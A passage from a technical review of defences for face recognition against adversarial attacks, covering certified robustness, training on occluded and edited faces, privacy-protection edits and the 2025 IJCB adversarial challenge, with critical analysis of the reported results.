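Pautov and colleagues tested this on bird species and everyday objects, not faces, but the same limit applies to face verification. Let $d$ be the ordinary, unsquared distance between the smoothed embedding and a fixed enrolled one, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. A change of size $r$ in the picture can alter $d$ by at most $Lr$, so the decision can't change as long as

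$$r<\frac{|\tau-d|}{L}$$

This rules out dodging for a genuine pair below the threshold. The same formula rules out impersonation for an impostor pair above it, because the limit holds for movement in every direction. The amount of protection can differ between pairs. With $\sigma=0.5$, a threshold of 1.0 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a genuine pair at distance 0.6 is safe up to a change of 0.25, while an impostor pair at 1.2 is safe only up to about 0.125.

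A program can average over only a sample of the possible noise patterns, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. Pautov and colleagues start with 1,000 noisy copies of an image and add more if the result is still unclear. Certifying one image took about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses the same kind of averaging to certify which image in a collection is closest to a query, a task much like identification.

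Smoothing has given poor results on face models so far. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) tried to certify three of them against edits to visible features of the face, and found "remarkably low" certified accuracy for edits that preserve identity. Its conclusion that stronger attacks can fool these models goes too far, because failing to prove a model safe doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

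### Networks that cannot stretch distances

Designers can also build the limit into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never moves farther than the input does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an overview of this approach, explains that most standard networks have some such limit, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. When the value is known, a certificate needs only one pass through the network, without thousands of noisy copies. *LipSim* (2023) applied the idea to a measure of how alike two images look.

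Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, present what they describe as the first certificate for open-set face recognition. Face systems compare angles, whereas the limit concerns distances. A change of size $r$ in the picture moves the embedding by at most $r$ before the system scales it to length one. If the unscaled embedding has length $R$, the change can turn it by at most $\arcsin(r/R)$. A change of size 1 can therefore turn an embedding of length 10 by at most about 6 degrees, but one of length 2 by up to 30 degrees.

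This agrees with Paik and colleagues' finding that the certified size of change is proportional to the length of the embedding. They also found that the usual training methods give very small guarantees, and they propose a different method to enlarge them. A likely reason is that angular losses don't depend on length, so nothing in training encourages long embeddings.

As with smoothing, the certificate covers both dodging and impersonation, but only for small changes. Kim and colleagues fooled the certified model with generated faces, which are far outside its guarantee. The adversarially trained models in their test resisted the same attack.

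### Worn patches and patch certificates

A patch makes large changes to a small number of pixels. The 10 × 10 square used against the disentangled-pair defence contains 300 colour values. If each moves by half the brightness range, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is $0.5\sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7. Smoothed embeddings are at most 2 apart, so smoothing can't certify robustness to a change larger than $2/L$, or about $2.5\sigma$. Certifying against this patch would therefore require $\sigma$ to be about 3.5 times the full brightness range, and that much noise would hide the face. Even a faint change of 8/255 to every value of a 112 × 112 picture has an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1, so these guarantees don't cover all of RobFR's training budget either.

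Patch certificates limit the area of the change rather than its magnitude. *PatchCensor* (2021) classifies an image many times, hiding a different region each time, so that any possible patch is completely hidden at least once. If a clean image gets the same label every time, a patch can't change that label unnoticed, because the version with the patch hidden still gets the original label, which would differ from any new one. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. *MRCert* (2026), a newer method tested on ordinary image classes, warns that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer if the model already misclassified the clean image.

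Large patches remain difficult to defend against. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) found that a leading patch certificate of the time failed for rectangles covering more than 10% of the image. The stickers in the FACESEC benchmark cover about twice that area.

No patch certificate for open-set face verification appears to have been published by October 2026. The masking argument could in principle work with "match" and "no match" as its two labels, but the designer would have to decide what to do when the masked versions disagree. If the system accepts a face only when every version matches, an impersonator fails because the version that hides the patch shows a stranger, but a dodger has to spoil only one version. Accepting a face when any version matches would stop the dodger, provided the face is still recognisable with the patch hidden, but would give an impersonator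 many chances to be accepted. The system could also call for a human check whenever the versions disagree, but genuine users might trigger many checks because some masks would hide their eyes.

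## Training on occluded faces: rectangular patches tested against glasses, stickers and masks

A designer who cannot certify a face model against patches can still train it on them. Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), the main competitor in the disentangled-pair tests, trains the model on rectangular patches. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) introduced DOA as a general defence for image classifiers and tested it on faces and traffic signs. Attackers wear glasses, stickers and masks, so DOA is useful only if training on rectangles also protects against other shapes.

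### Training on the worst rectangle

DOA is adversarial training with a different set of allowed changes. With $M_R$ marking the pixels inside a rectangle $R$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{R,\,\delta}\,L_\theta(x+M_R\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The rectangle has a fixed size but can be placed anywhere in the image, and its pixels can take any colour. The attack is untargeted, as in PGD-AT.

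Searching for the best position and colours together would be very slow, so the program settles the position first. It slides a plain grey rectangle over the photograph and keeps the position where the model does worst. In the face experiments, the rectangle measures 100 × 50 pixels, which is 10% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and has 21,875 possible positions. Because there are so many, Wu and colleagues also offer a faster search that uses the gradient to find a few positions where the pixels affect the loss most, and tries the grey rectangle only there. PGD then fills the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The worst position for a grey rectangle needn't be the worst for a patterned one, so the search can miss the strongest attack.

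Training on faint noise prepares a model poorly for wearable attacks. The RobFR models were trained on changes of at most eight brightness steps per pixel, while printed glasses can turn a black pixel white, which is about 32 times as large a change. A model can also resist faint noise across the whole face and still depend heavily on one small area, such as the eyes. DOA repeatedly covers the area the model currently relies on most, which should force it to use the rest of the face as well. Wu and colleagues tested PGD-AT and randomised smoothing against three well-known physical attacks, including adversarial glasses and stickers on a stop sign, and found that neither helped much.

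DOA did much better against the glasses. The face experiment used a closed-set version of VGGFace, an older recognition network, and Tong and colleagues put the improvement at 80%. They presumably mean percentage points. In their own test, the undefended VGGFace named only 1% of faces correctly under this attack, and a relative gain of 80% would leave it below 2%. When they retrained VGGFace with DOA themselves, it named more than 70% correctly, which is broadly consistent. The two results aren't fully independent, because two of DOA's three designers also worked on FACESEC. (That also makes it hard to dismiss the failures below as the work of a rival group.)

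### The attacks and the undefended systems

FACESEC varies the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal and what it calls capability, which is whether the attacker can make a new pattern for every photograph or needs one that works for a whole group. To find a shared pattern, the program repeatedly improves it for the face in the group on which it currently works least well.

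The benchmark covers VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers. For the closed-set tests, Tong and colleagues gave each network a new final layer for 100 people and trained it on 150 photographs of each person. They tested it on one further photograph per person, so one percentage point in the closed-set results is one photograph.

All three wearable attacks ran for 200 rounds. Glasses and stickers can have a different colour at every pixel. The face mask has a coarser pattern because cloth doesn't take fine print well. The pattern is a grid of 16 × 8 coloured squares, each ten pixels wide, so the whole mask measures 160 × 80 pixels, or about 26% of the picture, before the program bends it to fit the face.

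With full knowledge of the undefended closed-set systems, the attacks had these success rates:

| System | Glasses: dodging | Glasses: impersonation | Stickers: dodging | Stickers: impersonation | Mask: dodging | Mask: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 89% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 77% |
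| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 67% | 94% | 58% | 99% | 60% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 98% | 58% | 95% | 50% | 99% | 73% |

Dodging almost always worked. Impersonation was about as easy on VGGFace and FaceNet but clearly harder on the ArcFace networks. The undefended RobFR models showed the opposite pattern. The difference is probably due to the closed-set design, in which a dodger succeeds if identified as any of 99 wrong people. The target was always the next person on the list, so the impersonator couldn't choose someone who looked similar.

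The three shapes look equally dangerous in this table because nearly every dodging attack succeeds. They differ much more when one pattern has to work for 20 people:

| System | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 9% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 62% | 61% | 91% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 7% | 0% | 72% |

The table shows dodging rates, again for an attacker with full knowledge. It omits the other two ArcFace networks because their published mask results are identical for every group size, which may be a copying error. The mask was the strongest of the three attacks on every system, even without any defence.

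### After retraining with rectangles

Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set systems with DOA and attacked them again. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against VGGFace and all three ArcFace networks, though glasses and stickers succeeded less than 30% of the time against VGGFace. For FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against glasses and stickers.

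The contrast between FaceNet and the other systems is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 test photographs, a rate of 24% has a sampling error of about eight or nine points in either direction, and the gap is more than 46 points.

The scoring is a bigger worry, because FACESEC defines the attack success rate as one minus the accuracy, so a photograph that the model would have misnamed anyway counts as a successful attack. This hardly matters for the undefended systems. Stickers made without any knowledge of the model "succeeded" on at most 5% of photographs, so the ordinary error rate can't be much higher. It could be higher after retraining, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean faces, and Tong and colleagues don't report that accuracy for the retrained systems. Some of the mask successes against the ArcFace networks may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

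This doesn't undermine the VGGFace result. The network correctly identifies more than 70% of faces under glasses or stickers, so its accuracy on clean faces must be about as high or higher, yet it correctly identifies fewer than 30% under a mask. Training on rectangles therefore protected it against glasses and stickers but not against masks.

Tong and colleagues conclude that how well the defence works depends on the kind of change and on the network architecture. The evidence that the kind of change matters is good. The effect of architecture is less certain, because VGGFace, FaceNet and the ArcFace networks had also been trained on different data before the experiment, and ArcFace used a different loss. Only the three ArcFace networks share both data and loss, and masks defeated all of them.

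### Why the masks got through

A mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, so even a plain one removes information that identifies the wearer. If that loss explained the failures, the adversarial pattern would be almost irrelevant and no training method could help much. Putting plain masks on the same faces would test this directly, but Tong and colleagues report no such control.

Their transferred attacks are a rough stand-in. A mask made to fool one network covers just as much of the face when the attacker tries it on another, but its pattern isn't tailored to the second network. Masks made with a single substitute network and the simplest transfer method defeated the undefended systems in 18% to 28% of cases, compared with 99% to 100% for tailored masks. If a plain mask does no more harm than an adversarial one made for the wrong network, covering the lower face accounts for at most 28 percentage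 points of the tailored masks' success rate, and the pattern accounts for the rest.

The retrained FaceNet's results are a second reason to doubt that lost information is the main problem. It correctly identified 76% of people even under tailored masks, so the visible part of the face usually contained enough information to tell 100 people apart. The other four networks failed to use that information. The upper face might not be enough in a search through thousands of people.

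The covered area is a more promising explanation, but the total area alone can't account for the results, because the retrained VGGFace resisted stickers that cover about twice as much of the picture as a 100 × 50 rectangle. The stickers are separate pieces, though. Three pieces adding up to 20% of the picture would average about 3,300 pixels each, less than the rectangle's 5,000, whereas the mask is one block of 12,800. A 100 × 50 rectangle could never hide the whole lower face, so the training would never have required the model to recognize a face without it. This comparison assumes that Tong and colleagues kept the original rectangle size for retraining, which they don't state. Wu and colleagues compared several rectangle sizes, but against glasses. Retraining with a rectangle as large as the mask would be a simple test of this explanation.

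The rectangle's position may also matter. If a grey rectangle does the most damage over the eyes, DOA would cover the eyes in most training photographs and train the model to depend more on the nose and mouth, which a mask hides. That would explain why VGGFace resists glasses but not masks. The search should correct for this to some extent, because once the model depends on the mouth, the mouth becomes the worst place for the rectangle. Tong and colleagues don't report how often the rectangles landed on each part of the face during training. Those counts would show whether FaceNet, which had the opposite results, had more of them on the lower face.

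Describing the failure as one against "grid-level" patterns points to the coarseness of the mask. But the mask is the only grid attack in the benchmark, so the effect of its coarseness can't be separated from the effects of its size and position. Coarseness also restricts the attacker, who chooses 128 colours, or 384 numbers, for the mask, compared with around 30,000 for the stickers. An attacker free to colour every pixel could reproduce any grid pattern, so a coarse pattern cannot be stronger in itself.

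A coarse pattern could still be unfamiliar to the defended model. PGD tends to fill the training rectangles with fine speckle, and a network that has learned to disregard speckle may still respond to blocks about as large as a facial feature. To separate the effect of coarseness from that of the mask's size or position, an experimenter could put fine patterns on the mask and coarse grids on the stickers. If the retrained VGGFace resisted the finely patterned mask, coarseness would be the likely cause of the earlier failure, but if it failed again, the mask's size or position would be the likely cause.

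The loss of identity information fits the results least well of these explanations. The size of the unbroken covered area fits VGGFace's results best, but it doesn't explain why FaceNet performed better against the largest attack than against the smaller ones.

### One goal and one kind of system

Tong and colleagues attacked the retrained systems only by dodging. Their results show that dodging can still succeed after retraining with DOA, but not whether impersonation would have succeeded less often.

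Testing impersonation on the same retrained systems would not be enough to show that DOA protects less well against dodging, because dodging was already easier without DOA. On the undefended 101-layer ArcFace network, stickers succeeded in 95% of dodging attempts and 50% of impersonation attempts. A fair test would compare how far each rate fell after DOA, but the results that Arvinte and colleagues report don't allow this comparison.

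Every retrained system in FACESEC was also closed-set, so the results are weaker evidence about phones or watchlists. In tests without defenses, one sticker pattern shared by 20 people never fooled the closed-set version of the 101-layer ArcFace network, but it succeeded in 97% of dodging attempts on the open-set version. For glasses, the figures were 2% and 65%. The closed-set network had trained on 150 photographs of each person it had to name, whereas the open-set network had a single reference photograph of someone new and a strict threshold, both of which make dodging easier.

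Even without a defence, dodging attacks using wearables transferred better between the open-set systems than impersonation attacks did. Glasses and stickers made to attack one network typically let the wearer dodge another about 20% of the time. Impersonation attacks using any of the three wearables mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time when transferred to another network.

A designer could train an open-set model with DOA by using class labels and then discarding the final layer, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained with faint noise. The FACESEC tests don't include such a model, so they don't show whether masks would defeat it as often as they defeated the retrained closed-set networks.

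## Training on edited faces: StyleAT against untargeted attacks

The attacks described so far add faint noise or a patterned patch to a photograph. An attacker can also edit the face itself, for example by making it look slightly older or turning the head, while keeping the photograph ordinary-looking. Researchers call this a semantic attack because it changes features that people can see and name. Shapira and colleagues designed StyleAT to train face models against such edits, specifically when they are used for dodging.

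### The attacker in the tests

The attacker edits one of two photographs of the same person and submits it as a file. The attack succeeds if the system no longer matches the pair, so robust accuracy here is the share of these edited pairs that the system still matches. In some tests the attacker has full access to the defended model, and in others only to the model as it was before the defence. The attacker doesn't print, wear or photograph anything, so the setting is closer to a social media upload or a remote identity check than to a street camera.

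Shapira and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false match rate (FMR) on clean pairs, which is more lenient than NIST's draft limit for online logins. The same edits would succeed more often with a stricter threshold.

The StyleAT paper uses untargeted attacks based on the intuition that they are harder to defend against than impersonation. The RobFR measurements give some reason to doubt this, since attackers with full access usually needed smaller changes for impersonation than for dodging on undefended models.

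Shapira and colleagues argue against using a detector to reject every edited picture, though this might seem simpler than retraining the model. They say many edits are harmless beauty filters, so the detector would often turn away legitimate users. An attacker with full access can also fool the detector.

### How BoundStyle edits a face

StyleAT trains on edited faces generated by an attack called BoundStyle. BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Similar codes give similar faces, so a small change to the code might add a beard or alter the lighting.

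The program first finds a code $l$ that reproduces the attacker's photograph, and adjusts the generator slightly to make the copy more exact. It then looks for a change $\delta$ to the code that makes the new picture as dissimilar as possible from the enrolled photograph $x^r$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\; s\big(G(l+\delta),\,x^r\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $s$ is again cosine similarity, and $\beta$ is the edit budget. The search works much like PGD, with a random start and 30 rounds, but it uses the gradient to change the code instead of changing the pixels directly.

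Nobody tells the program which features to edit. Shapira and colleagues found that its most common direction of change made faces look older, with thinner hair and more beard. Others changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, made the face look younger, turned the head or altered the width of the face.

### Combining three triplet losses

StyleAT starts with a finished face model and fine-tunes it on 52,269 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. With $T(a)$ for the triplet loss when $a$ is the anchor, the total is a weighted sum over three versions of the anchor:

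$$L=\lambda_1\,T(x)+\lambda_2\,T(x_{\text{edit}})+\lambda_3\,T(x_{\text{pix}})$$

The first version, $x$, is the clean photograph, included so that the model can still recognise ordinary faces. BoundStyle edits the photograph to produce the second, $x_{\text{edit}}$. The third, $x_{\text{pix}}$, adds a pixel attack to the edited face, because some attacks that appear to rely on visible edits also hide faint noise in the picture. The weights add up to one, and Shapira and colleagues chose 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for a ResNet model and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for RepVGG, another convolutional network.

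All three losses compare the anchor with a different photograph of the same person, as a real system would, whereas the disentangled-pair defence uses a reconstruction of the same photograph. The stranger in each triplet is the person the altered face most resembles, but the face is never edited to resemble that stranger, so training doesn't include impersonation.

To save time, StyleAT runs BoundStyle for only three rounds during training, with an edit budget of 3. A full BoundStyle attack takes about 8 seconds per picture, and DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind, takes about 79. StyleAT goes through its training pairs eight times. Attacking one photograph from every pair on each pass would take about 40 days on a single graphics processor with the full BoundStyle attack, and about 380 days with DiffPrivate. These are rough estimates, because the timings come from attacking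 one picture at a time on a different processor. The actual training took about four days on eight processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparing the latent codes and the generator.

The short attack is only a little weaker. Against the undefended ResNet on LFW, 30 rounds at budget 3 reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 39.5%, and three rounds reduced it to 51.2%, about four fifths of that drop. DiffPrivate would be a poor choice for a short attack because its first ten rounds barely lowered accuracy.

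### Results when the attacker knows the defence

The table shows ResNet's robust accuracy under the full 30-round attack, where the attacker has full access to each model. The last row comes from a separate study in which 181 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The edited pictures in that study came from both test sets.

| Test set and model | Budget 1 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
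|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, undefended | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW, DOA | 94.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| LFW, StyleAT | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face, undefended | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face, DOA | 82.7% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 28.9% |
| VGG-Face, StyleAT | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |
| People, both sets | 64.8% | 57.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |

On LFW, StyleAT cut the dodging success rate by nearly half at budget 2, from 29.2% to 15.7%, but by less than a fifth at budget 3, from 60.5% to 49.3%. On VGG-Face, the gain at budget 1.5 was slightly larger than on LFW, but at budget 3 it was almost zero. The rise from 34.6% to 35.3% corresponds to a single pair out of the 156 in that test set.

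The introduction to the StyleAT paper gives gains of up to 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, but the largest gains in its table of attacks with full access are 15.3 and 20.9 points, both for RepVGG on LFW.

The human results make the last column less important. People recognised about 85% of the unedited pairs but only a third of those edited at budget 3. A model that rejects such a pair gives the same answer as most people, so it is debatable whether that is a mistake. Shapira and colleagues accordingly call the largest budgets stress tests. Even at budget 1, human accuracy fell by about 20 points, so the smaller edits don't fully preserve identity either. The participants probably didn't know most of the people in the photographs, though, and friends would do better.

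DOA, which trains on patterned rectangles, gave no reliable protection. At budget 3 it lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points for both networks on both test sets. Each drop could be due to chance, and the drops aren't independent because both networks were tested on the same pairs of photographs, but accuracy fell in all four cases. Training a network to cope with one covered part of a face helps little against an edit that changes the whole face.

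Thirty rounds may be too few to test the hardened models, where the search may be harder. Shapira and colleagues chose that number after checking that longer attacks gained little against an undefended model, but they report no such check for the hardened ones. Their whole evaluation also uses only 372 pairs.

All of those pairs are genuine, so they don't show how the hardened models would handle impersonation, and neither does the clean FMR of 1%. A model that has learned to ignore age or the shape of a nose might be worse at separating people who look alike, and a threshold set mostly on unrelated strangers could hide that. The natural test would be an impersonator who edits a face towards a similar-looking victim.

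### DiffPrivate, an attack left out of training

*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The main version of the method works backwards from the photograph to find the codes that would generate it. It then adjusts a code so that the finished picture's embedding moves towards another person's, and uses a mask to confine the changes to the face.

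StyleAT also improved accuracy against this attack, which wasn't used in its training. The results below are for ResNet on LFW with full access. The columns give the size of the change to the code, which isn't comparable with BoundStyle's budget.

| Training | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.8% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| DOA | 85.6% | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| StyleAT without the pixel loss | 79.6% | 46.3% | 38.0% |
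| StyleAT | 86.6% | 54.2% | 47.2% |

More than half of StyleAT's gain at sizes 5 and 6 comes from the pixel loss. The training includes this loss because Shapira and colleagues had found faint noise in DiffPrivate's pictures. DiffPrivate therefore influenced the design, which makes it a weaker test of unfamiliar attacks than its absence from the training data suggests. Against BoundStyle, the pixel loss changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction.

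The noise would also explain why DOA did about as well as StyleAT here. Training on DOA's finely patterned rectangles may make a model less sensitive to fine noise elsewhere in the image. That would help more against DiffPrivate, which adds such noise, than against BoundStyle, which adds very little.

### Attackers who do not know about the defence

StyleAT's gains are much larger when the attacker prepares the edits on the undefended model and the operator then switches to the hardened one. For RepVGG on LFW, with DiffPrivate at size 6, robust accuracy was 38.0% without a defence and 88.9% with StyleAT. When the attacker had access to the hardened model, it was only 50.0%, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared.

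Adversarial training may not explain all of the 88.9%. DiffPrivate's edits, at least when their size is limited, often fail on models other than the one they were made for. SwinT, which has a different architecture, was 49% accurate when attacked directly but 90% to 97% accurate on edits made for the convolutional networks. Retraining RepVGG on clean faces might also have weakened the attack, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that control. BoundStyle's edits transfer better between models, so StyleAT's gain of up to 33.3 points against unaware BoundStyle attackers is more convincing.

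Cleaning the picture before recognition gave mixed results in the same setting. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Simple filters such as JPEG compression and blurring can remove faint noise but can't reverse edits such as aging a face. They raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate and by no more than 6 against BoundStyle.

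### Dodging as privacy protection

Every dodge that StyleAT prevents is a success for a police watchlist, but Le and Carlsson built DiffPrivate for people who don't want strangers to identify them from their photographs. Companies and police forces copy pictures from social media and use face recognition to link new photographs to names. Users can't control those new photographs, but they can edit the ones they post. The similarity between two embeddings is the same in either order, so it doesn't matter whether the edited picture is the new one or the stored one.

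Privacy tools usually aim at dodging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, give two reasons for preferring it to impersonation. A face edited to match someone else may still resemble its owner, who could then appear second on the list of candidates. The edit could also falsely implicate the other person. DiffPrivate steers each face towards another person's, but Le and Carlsson count a photograph as protected when it no longer matches the original, which is the test for dodging.

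By that measure, 87% to 99% of their edited photographs were protected against three models that they had neither inspected nor queried. This seems to conflict with the StyleAT tests, where DiffPrivate's edits carried over poorly, but the test conditions differed. Shapira and colleagues limited the size of the edits and used no second model to check them, while Le and Carlsson checked each picture against a second model up to three times. Le and Carlsson also used a stricter threshold, at an FMR of 0.1%, which makes dodging easier.

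People are still developing such tools, including some for use in front of cameras. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes a pixel mask that users can apply to all their photographs. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) design patterns for the face itself and present them as protection against mass surveillance. The same patterns could help a wanted person avoid recognition by a police camera. A defence that stops one use will also stop the other, so whether it does good depends on who runs the system and whom they are looking for.

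Unlike a person dodging a camera, someone protecting photographs can't update the protection once the pictures have been copied, while the recognition system can keep improving. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues make this point in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) about tools meant to corrupt the training of face models, but it also applies to edits that only prevent a match. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three protection tools on the commercial services of Amazon and Face++, and most of the protected photographs still matched their originals. They were arguing for their own alternative, which replaces the face with a similar-looking synthetic one. Le and Carlsson themselves write that they can't guarantee DiffPrivate will keep working as defences improve.

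Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion, writing that hardened models "still recognize faces protected with such edits". The tests with unaware attackers fit this situation best, because the user edits the photograph first and the operator retrains the model later. In the RepVGG example, 62% of the edited photographs escaped a match before the operator adopted StyleAT, and 11% did afterwards.

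## Attacks carried over from other models: the 2025 IJCB challenge and earlier robust-model tests

Youverse, a Portuguese company, and the University of Coimbra organised a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested four defended systems against transferred attacks. The attacks were all computed on one substitute model (the surrogate), and the competition reported dodging and impersonation separately. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes the rules and results.

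### The resilience track

The competition had one track for detecting altered pictures and another, the resilience track, for face models that keep working on them. Teams received clean photographs from the LFW and CelebA face datasets, along with versions altered by ten attack methods. The final test used photographs the teams never saw, similar in quality to visa pictures. It had 11,000 clean genuine pairs, 100,000 clean impostor pairs, 44,000 dodging attacks (which the organisers call evasion) and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The surrogate was an open-source ArcFace model that did not compete.

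Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model that receives a blurred copy of each picture. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the fine noise that gradient attacks add. A team called Gradient Ascent entered two versions of a system in which one network tries to restore the clean picture and a second computes the embedding. SaeidUCC submitted the fourth entry, a Siamese network that passes both photographs through the same weights, and trained it adversarially with PGD.

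The organisers write that all models were trained only on the supplied data, but the winner's FaceNet had been pretrained on CASIA-WebFace. This pretraining may partly explain its equal error rate (EER) of only 4.11% on clean pairs, compared with about 13% for Gradient Ascent and 39.24% for SaeidUCC.

The ranking used a robustness score that combines the EER under attack with the attack success rate (ASR):

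$$R=(1-\text{EER})\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

Against dodging attacks made with PI-FGSM, for example, the winner had an EER of 11.68% and the attacks succeeded 40.63% of the time, so its score was 0.883 × 0.594, or about 0.52. Over all attacks, the winner scored 0.51, the two Gradient Ascent entries 0.42 each, and SaeidUCC 0.24.

The score can mislead when it covers impersonation alone. A useless model with an EER of 50% and a threshold so strict that it rejects everyone would score 0.50, because no impersonation would succeed, while SaeidUCC's network scored only 0.31. The two rates that make up the score are more informative separately.

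### Dodging and impersonation with the same attacks

The organisers used four methods for dodging but only two for impersonation, so a fair comparison of the goals has to stay with the two they used for both. PI-FGSM, which adds noise in small patches, was among the ten methods that the teams could train on. SI-FGSM, which is designed to transfer well between models, was new to them. The attacks had these success rates:

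| Submission | PI-FGSM: dodging | PI-FGSM: impersonation | SI-FGSM: dodging | SI-FGSM: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma (blur) | 40.63% | 19.84% | 14.00% | 6.10% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 0 (restoration) | 27.57% | 13.87% | 20.81% | 10.86% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 1 (restoration) | 30.52% | 14.07% | 21.90% | 11.18% |
| SaeidUCC (adversarial training) | 41.15% | 46.82% | 41.30% | 47.08% |

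Against the first three submissions, dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation with either method. Two of the three come from one team and share a design, so the three submissions amount to two independent cases. The samples are large enough to rule out chance.

The threshold is a more serious concern. A strict threshold makes dodging easier, and Tremoço and colleagues don't state which threshold they used to count successes. The EER offers a check because it doesn't depend on a threshold chosen in advance.

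| Submission | EER, no attack | PI-FGSM: dodging | PI-FGSM: impersonation | SI-FGSM: dodging | SI-FGSM: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.11% | 11.68% | 7.09% | 6.46% | 4.48% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 0 | 12.90% | 16.65% | 13.04% | 15.03% | 12.45% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 1 | 13.11% | 17.51% | 13.36% | 15.43% | 12.65% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.24% | 39.74% | 41.09% | 39.78% | 41.15% |

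Dodging again did more damage than impersonation to the first three submissions. Impersonation barely changed Gradient Ascent's EER, which fell slightly below its clean value with SI-FGSM, perhaps because the attacked pairs differed from the clean ones. The threshold may have widened the gap in success rates, but it can't fully explain it.

SaeidUCC's network shows the opposite pattern in both tables, although the organisers write that robustness scores were consistently higher for impersonation "Across all teams". With PI-FGSM, it scored 0.35 against dodging and 0.31 against impersonation, and the scores with SI-FGSM were almost the same. Their claim holds for this network only if the dodging average includes the two methods that nobody used for impersonation.

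The exception is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because this network was poor at recognising faces even before any attack. Its EER was then 39.24%, where random guessing gives 50%. If its threshold was near the point of equal errors, ordinary mistakes would account for roughly 39 of the 41 percentage points of dodging success and 39 of the 47 points of impersonation success. The adversarially trained models in RobFR were far more accurate. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the poor result to implementation details and a mismatch between the training and test attacks.

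### No undefended baseline, and no attacker who knew the defence

The challenge results don't show how much any of the defences helped, because the published tables don't include the winning FaceNet without its blur or Gradient Ascent's recognition network without the restoration step. Some of the winner's resistance may come from being unlike the surrogate, since attacks often transfer poorly between models with different architectures and training data.

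The missing baseline matters even more when comparing dodging with impersonation. In the FACESEC tests on undefended open-set systems, transferred dodging attacks with glasses and stickers also succeeded roughly twice as often as transferred impersonation attacks. The gap in the challenge may therefore be a feature of transferred attacks that the defences did not change. The attacks and models differ too much for the similar ratios to settle the question, but the similarity is a good reason not to credit blurring or restoration with stopping impersonation in particular.

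None of the attacks took the defences into account either. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it when computing the gradient, and so produce noise that still works after blurring. The winner's results suggest that such noise exists. PI-FGSM dodging attacks succeeded against the winning defence almost three times as often as SI-FGSM ones, although PI-FGSM was the method the teams had been able to study. Noise that comes in patches is probably harder to blur away than noise that varies from pixel to pixel. The organisers call the blur "remarkably effective" based on its result against SI-FGSM impersonation, the attack it resisted best.

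### Black grids and corrupted pixels

The other two dodging methods don't use a surrogate's gradient. Grid occlusion draws a grid of black lines over the face. The most-significant-bit attack changes the leading binary digits of the pixel values, which affect brightness the most, and visibly damages the image. Biometric Update's *Youverse run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low tech attacks* (2025) calls the technology rudimentary, but these methods beat the defended systems more often than the gradient attacks did.

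| Submission | Grid: success | Grid: EER | Corrupted bits: success | Corrupted bits: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 71.09% | 24.17% | 81.75% | 22.89% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 0 | 73.15% | 30.09% | 99.95% | 50.65% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 1 | 72.95% | 30.35% | 99.95% | 50.63% |
| SaeidUCC | 53.83% | 42.82% | 94.98% | 55.49% |

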